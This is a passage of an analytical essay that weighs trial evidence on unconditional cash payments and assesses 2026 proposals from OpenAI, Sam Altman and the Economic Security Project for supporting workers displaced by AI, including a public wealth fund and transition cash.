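The journalist Kelsey Piper made a fuller sceptical case in The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would*. She based her argument on the similar results of the larger trials. Besides OpenResearch and Baby's First Years, she cited a trial in Compton, California, that paid $500 a month for two years and found no significant effect on psychological well-being, financial security or food insecurity. The Compton recipients' other income fell by an average of $333 a month. In Denver, 44% of homeless people who received $1,000 a month had found housing by the end of the trial, compared with 43% of those who received $50.

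Piper also accused researchers and the press of obscuring weak results by emphasising small positive ones. Vivalt told her that larger, more trustworthy trials had generally produced less favourable results, and that the press seemed to prefer small pilots with good news. Piper still supported cash in emergencies and for groups such as pregnant women and victims of domestic violence. A Los Angeles programme had reduced partner violence among people who had experienced it before, although its recipients overall had worse psychological distress. For chronic poverty, Piper wanted better education, health care and housing.

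She overstated the OpenResearch result when she wrote that recipients worked less "but nothing else improved". Recipients also spent more, and more of them paid for their own housing. Her main point still holds, because those gains did not bring lasting improvements in health, work or well-being.

In *Mad Libs*, a debate in the same magazine, columnist Matt Bruenig and Piper then argued over whether these were the right things to measure. Bruenig said that welfare states pay cash because about half the population is outside the labour market at any time and needs income from somewhere else. He imagined a researcher solemnly reporting that a pensioner still has no job after years of payments. As Social Security pensions expanded, poverty among older Americans fell from 35% to 10%. The larger child tax credit halved child poverty in 2021, and the credit's expiry doubled it again. Poverty is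 also often temporary. Only 42% of people who were poor in 2022 were still poor in 2023.

Bruenig made a weaker argument when he called the American trials "technically" nonrandom because they recruited volunteers. Using volunteers limits who the results apply to, but randomly assigning them still makes the comparison fair. He also cited a Finnish trial with compulsory participation, in which cash improved life satisfaction, stress and health. Piper replied that "Be Finland" is not a law anyone can pass, and that American politicians still have to decide whether the next dollar would do more good as cash, housing or health care.

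Both have a point, because they are answering different questions. Cash plainly gets money to people without wages, and the OpenResearch households kept most of what they received. If the aim is to help people into better jobs or better health, the results of the large trials are not encouraging. Yglesias (2025), in *What cash can and can't do*, also found the results disappointing, and was annoyed by people on the left who said that reducing poverty had been the only point. ESP had promised more than that. Its 2024 press release argued for economic mobility and entrepreneurship, so Bruenig's defence of cash does little to support ESP's claims. His defence is more useful for thinking about people who lose their jobs, because their first problem is the missing wage.

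### "Will not work alone"

ESP acknowledged limits throughout, using the phrase "not a silver bullet" in 2024 and "not a cure all" in 2025, when it called cash a powerful tool "at critical moments". Hughes told Ludden he hoped people would learn from the studies that "a guaranteed income will not work alone", since $500 or $1,000 a month could not overcome the rising costs of housing, health care, education and childcare. He suggested starting with payments "when the going gets rough", triggered automatically when rising unemployment signalled a recession.

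Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, preferred to top up wages. If someone lost a $40,000 job to automation and the only other work paid $25,000, he suggested, the government could make up the $15,000 difference, provided the person took the new job. That worker would have $40,000 a year, compared with $37,000 if they received $1,000 a month on top of the new wage. But the top-up would help only while there were jobs to take, whereas Hughes's recession payments would also reach people who couldn't find one. In July 2024, neither man was very worried about AI causing mass job losses. Both expected new technology to create new kinds of work, as it had before.

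## 2026: cash for displaced workers or a public share in AI wealth

In 2026, the Economic Security Project (ESP) and Altman each proposed help for people who lose work to AI. ESP wanted to pay them cash around the time they lost work. Altman now thought cash alone would not be enough, and wanted every citizen to own a share of the wealth AI creates.

### Altman's move from cash to ownership

Altman's 2021 plan had already paired cash with company shares. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, he suggested a different kind of share, "universal basic compute", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. TechSpot quoted him imagining that everybody would get a slice of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Someone without a wage would have to sell their slice to pay the rent, so their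 income would rise and fall with the price of computing. Altman did not work out the details. He still spoke well of cash, saying that if you could just give people money, "they would make good decisions".

Altman has been more doubtful about cash payments elsewhere. In an interview recounted in Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, he said he did not think simply receiving monthly cheques would be good for people. On April 30, 2026, he told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had. According to Asia Business Daily, he still considered a fixed payment useful in some ways, but he expected AI to upset the balance between labour and capital and thought people would then need a common stake in the gains.

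The OpenResearch results may have added to Altman's doubts about cash, but his interest in ownership came first. He proposed shares for every citizen in 2021, when the study's payments had barely begun, and universal basic compute two months before the first results came out. The reason he gave in April 2026 was about who will own the sources of income, which the study did not examine. Asia Business Daily described the results alongside his remarks but quoted nothing from him that connects the two.

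Other AI leaders have not all moved the same way. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, still names UBI as an option.

### What a public wealth fund could pay

OpenAI proposed its own plan, a public wealth fund, in a short paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" on April 6, 2026. The fund would hold investments for all citizens and pay them a share of the returns. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses that adopt AI. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue, works similarly.

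OpenAI did not say how large the starting contribution should be or who exactly should make it. Its paper, which Gardels quoted in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, left governments and the industry to work out together "how to best seed the Fund". The size matters because a lasting fund can pay out only a small part of its value each year. A fund that owned $100 billion of shares and paid out 4% a year would distribute $4 billion annually, or $16 to each of about 250 million American adults.

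That summer, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI had been discussing a donation of 1% to 5% with White House officials for more than a year. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. A 4% annual payout would give each adult about $7. Even if the company became ten times as valuable, the annual payment would be under $70.

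Senator Bernie Sanders wanted far more. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% of AI companies' shares, which his office said would create a $7 trillion fund. At the same payout rate, that fund could give each adult about $1,120 a year. If the companies gave 5% of their shares instead, the payment would be about $112.

None of these sums would replace a wage. Paying every adult the $1,000 a month that OpenResearch gave its recipients would cost $3 trillion a year, and a fund paying out 4% a year would need $75 trillion to cover it. In 2021, Altman valued all US companies at $50 trillion. He could promise $13,500 per adult in his plan that year because companies and landowners would have paid in every year and the government would have distributed the money immediately. A single donation of 5% is a much smaller policy than his 2021 plan.

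The payments would also vary with share prices. If the shares in Sanders's fund lost 40% of their value, a 4% payout would fall from $1,120 to about $670. Basing the payout on the fund's average value over several years would make the drop more gradual, and owning many kinds of companies would make it smaller, but people would still receive less after a long slump. Futurism objected that OpenAI would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts instead of expanding UBI or unemployment insurance.

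The objection is reasonable but incomplete. If AI replaces workers and makes its owners richer, the fund would grow as wages shrink, so its payments would rise when people need them most. But if an AI boom collapses, people could lose their jobs and their dividends together. OpenAI also proposed stronger unemployment support. As The Next Web described it, unemployment payments and wage insurance would rise automatically when measures of AI job loss passed a set level, then return to normal as conditions improved. These payments would go to people who had lost work, whereas the fund would pay everyone the same amount regardless of wealth or employment.

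As of July, the public stake was still an idea. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for it, although President Trump was interested and his administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the Financial Times report, described the talks as preliminary and said a deal would probably need the approval of Congress. It also gave a more self-interested motive for the offer, which was to keep good relations with the administration and head off a political backlash.

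### ESP's income floor

ESP published its own plan in the same month as OpenAI's paper. Becky Chao's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026) returned automation to the centre of ESP's work after years in which the group had campaigned mainly on poverty and inequality. It proposed an income floor for displaced workers, with direct cash to help them "weather the shock of labor market changes".

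The income floor was one of Chao's many proposals. She wanted more people to claim unemployment insurance, since only 26% of unemployed workers in 2022 had applied for it after leaving their last job. She wanted public health cover that did not depend on an employer, because most insured Americans under 65 get their insurance through work and would lose it along with their jobs. She suggested tax changes, partly because economists have found that the US tax code favours spending on robots and software over hiring people. Her competition proposals included rules to stop the few companies that control chips and cloud computing from favouring their own AI products.

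Chao warned that companies and governments should not use the cash to justify replacing workers, or as a substitute for giving workers a say in how employers adopt AI. This is a real risk for a group that shares its best-known policy with the technology industry. A company may find it easier to defend layoffs if the government is sending cash to the workers who lose their jobs.

She didn't specify how much the income floor would pay, how long it would last or how to decide who counts as displaced. Deciding who counts is especially difficult. A call centre might cut 50 jobs because of AI, weak sales and a move overseas, and nobody could say which workers AI had replaced. OpenAI's proposal for extra help after "industry-specific displacement" has the same problem. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compared the proposal to Trade Adjustment Assistance,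 a defunct federal programme whose strict rules kept many people hurt by foreign competition from getting help, and argued for better support for all unemployed workers. That approach seems sounder, because laid-off workers need income whatever caused the layoff.

It is also unclear how many people AI has displaced so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Chao had cited their earlier estimate of a 16% relative fall. A Statistics Canada study reported in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

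### Would OpenAI support such policies in law?

Both April papers called for stronger unemployment support, and Chao, too, discussed an "AI dividend" modelled on Alaska's fund. But Teri Olle, who directs ESP's advocacy arm in California, doubted that OpenAI would help pass any of these measures. "We have not so far seen OpenAI do the kinds of things" it was suggesting, she said in Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026).

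Olle had reason to be sceptical. Her group had co-sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had argued against a "patchwork" of state laws. Politico reported that Lehane did not name any legislation OpenAI might back to carry out its paper's proposals. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a major donor to a political group that ran advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had passed a law similar to SB 53. These disputes were about safety rules rather than cash, but they showed that people at OpenAI would spend money on legislation they cared about.

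OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory" and says that technology companies should not make such choices alone. In August, OpenAI announced $1 million in grants to 14 independent projects, with results due in 2027. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), one group will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes, and another will compare ways of spreading ownership, including public wealth funds. This work could make the ideas more practical, but $1 million is a very small sum for a company worth $850 billion, and the grants do not commit OpenAI to supporting any bill. The reported offer of shares would cost OpenAI far more if it became a firm commitment.

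### Cash at moments of transition

In August 2026, ESP made a broader case for cash. *Right on Time* (Hashash, Tellman and Semery-Palumbo, 2026) argued that a decade of pilots had shown cash to have "its largest and most consistent effects" when people's lives are changing. It proposed transition cash, unconditional money paid at moments such as a birth, a layoff or release from prison.

The reasoning begins with timing. A worker who loses a job may miss the rent, then lose the flat, and then struggle to find work without an address. A few thousand dollars in the first month could prevent this, but the same money a year later could not. Better-paid workers often receive severance pay for this purpose, while most low-paid workers do not.

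Hashash and colleagues also expected less resistance to cash that follows a recognised misfortune, because Americans already accept unemployment insurance and disaster aid. They hoped that each successful programme would build support for larger ones. They also suggested redirecting money from existing budgets for welfare, job training and foster care, so that states would not always need new funds. This would be easier to pass, but money moved out of job training no longer pays for training, so the case for the switch depends on whether cash does more good. In June, Fox News' *California guaranteed income advocacy group recommends permanent policy* (2026) had reported a more ambitious ESP plan for a permanent Californian programme funded by "dedicated local taxes".

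Some of the evidence for transition cash is good. In Philadelphia, researchers studied households on waiting lists for housing help, comparing 301 randomly chosen households that received a monthly cash rent subsidy with 725 that received no rent support. After two years, about 3 in 100 of the cash households had experienced homelessness, compared with 7 in 100 of the others. In Flint, Michigan, a programme paid every pregnant woman $1,500 and then $500 a month for the baby's first year. Premature births fell by 18% relative to similar cities, though the researchers did not assign the payments at random.

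Other results are much weaker than they look. Hashash and colleagues wrote that employment nearly doubled in a Seattle pilot, from 37% to 66%, but acknowledged in an endnote that the pilot had no control group and that recipients also had to attend monthly meetings with a case manager. They reported that homelessness among young people leaving foster care in New York fell from 13% to 1%. That survey also had no comparison group, and a separate analysis of city records found similarly low shelter use among people who did not get the cash. They wrote that 30% of participants in Austin had found better work or higher pay, but according to their endnote, the figure is 30% of the 64% whose job quality had changed, or about 19% of all participants.

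The evidence is thinnest for layoffs, the transition most relevant to AI. ESP cited four main pilots on work and job changes:

| Pilot | Whom it paid | Control group? |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | Parents aged 18 to 24 | Yes |
| Tacoma | Low-income working families | Yes |
| Seattle | People facing barriers to employment | No |
| Santa Fe | Community college students with children | No |

Hashash and colleagues do not describe any of the four as recruiting people who had just lost a job. The Baltimore trial comes closest to testing whether people change careers, because recipients applied for college or training at more than double the control group's rate. But OpenResearch's recipients also took up more training and did not clearly earn more degrees, so applications alone are a poor guide to later outcomes.

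ESP also settled on transitions after many general pilots had produced small or short-lived average effects, as Hashash and colleagues acknowledged. It is sensible to look for where a policy works best, but with more than 250 pilots and dozens of outcomes in each, some groups will show large gains by chance. The definition of a transition is also so broad that almost any successful pilot can be made to fit it, since it includes parenthood, college, illness, moving house and retirement. Baby's First Years began paying mothers around a birth, yet its main results were disappointing. ESP argues that researchers should have judged it by its immediate effects, such as extra spending on children.

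ESP's claim that cash works best at transitions is plausible, and the Philadelphia result is encouraging, but the claim remains unproven, and ESP cites no trial that tests it fairly. A fair test would pay the same amount to some people just after a disruption and to others at a calmer time, with a control group for each, and see whether the first group gained more.

### What poverty experiments can say about AI job loss

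Technology leaders often present payments to poor people as preparation for AI. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (October 2026) discussed Google-funded pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter who followed some of the recipients, described a young mother whose grandfather died two months into the programme. Her mother and sister moved in with her and slept on an air mattress and a couch. She was attending community college and helping support everyone. Tan said small pleasures, such as a birthday party at an amusement park, had made "all the difference" to the families he met.

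The money mattered to her, but her difficulties had nothing to do with AI. An article republished by the Economic Security Project contrasted the region's pilots, which had reached at least 10,000 people, with technology leaders' talk of a universal floor for workers adapting to a new economy. The pilots chose people by income, housing, family, race or gender, and so became targeted programmes for people in need.

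The OpenResearch study has the same limitation. Its recipients were poor, and $1,000 a month raised their household income by about 40%. The same payment would replace only a fifth of the pay of an office worker who loses a $60,000 salary. Employers were also hiring as the pandemic receded, so recipients who worked less were mostly choosing to, not failing to find jobs.

A national programme would also change the economy around it. One thousand recipients across 19 counties were too few to affect rents or wages. Payments to millions of people might push up rents, or the extra spending might keep local businesses open. The recipients knew their payments would end after three years, and some may have kept jobs they would have left if the money were permanent. Donors paid for everything, so the experiment did not show how people would work, invest or hire under the higher taxes that a government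 would probably need.

Some of the findings should still apply. Recipients spent most of the money on ordinary needs such as housing and food, and people with no wages would have even more reason to do so. Large enough payments would therefore protect living standards after a layoff. This is the strongest argument for an income floor, and it holds even if cash doesn't improve anyone's health or career.

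The fall in work would matter less if jobs became scarce. When each vacancy has many applicants and one person stops looking, someone else usually fills the job, so total employment barely changes. The study's estimate of 4.1 percentage points would then overstate the loss to the economy, although the people who stayed out of work might find it harder to return later.

The results on job quality are less encouraging for ESP, which hopes transition cash will give people time to find better work. Recipients did not end up in better jobs on average even when employers were hiring, and a weaker labour market would have fewer good jobs. Laid-off office workers might do better, since many have more education and savings than the study's participants, but the study can't show this. The early results offer some support for short-term payments, because stress and food insecurity fell mainly in the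 first year. A year of cash might therefore bring much of the relief that three years would.

The study provides even less evidence about Altman's fund. Recipients got a fixed sum every month and could plan around it, while a wealth fund would pay a dividend that changed from year to year. They also owned no share in a fund, so the study could not show whether ownership gives people the sense of a shared stake that Altman wants.

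A small new programme at least targets the right people. In March 2026, two non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, launched an "AI Dividend" of $1,000 a month for a year for 25 to 50 workers affected by AI, according to Asia Business Daily. Their initial $300,000 covers 25 people. The money would help those workers, but 25 people are far too few to show how cash affects the chances of finding another job.
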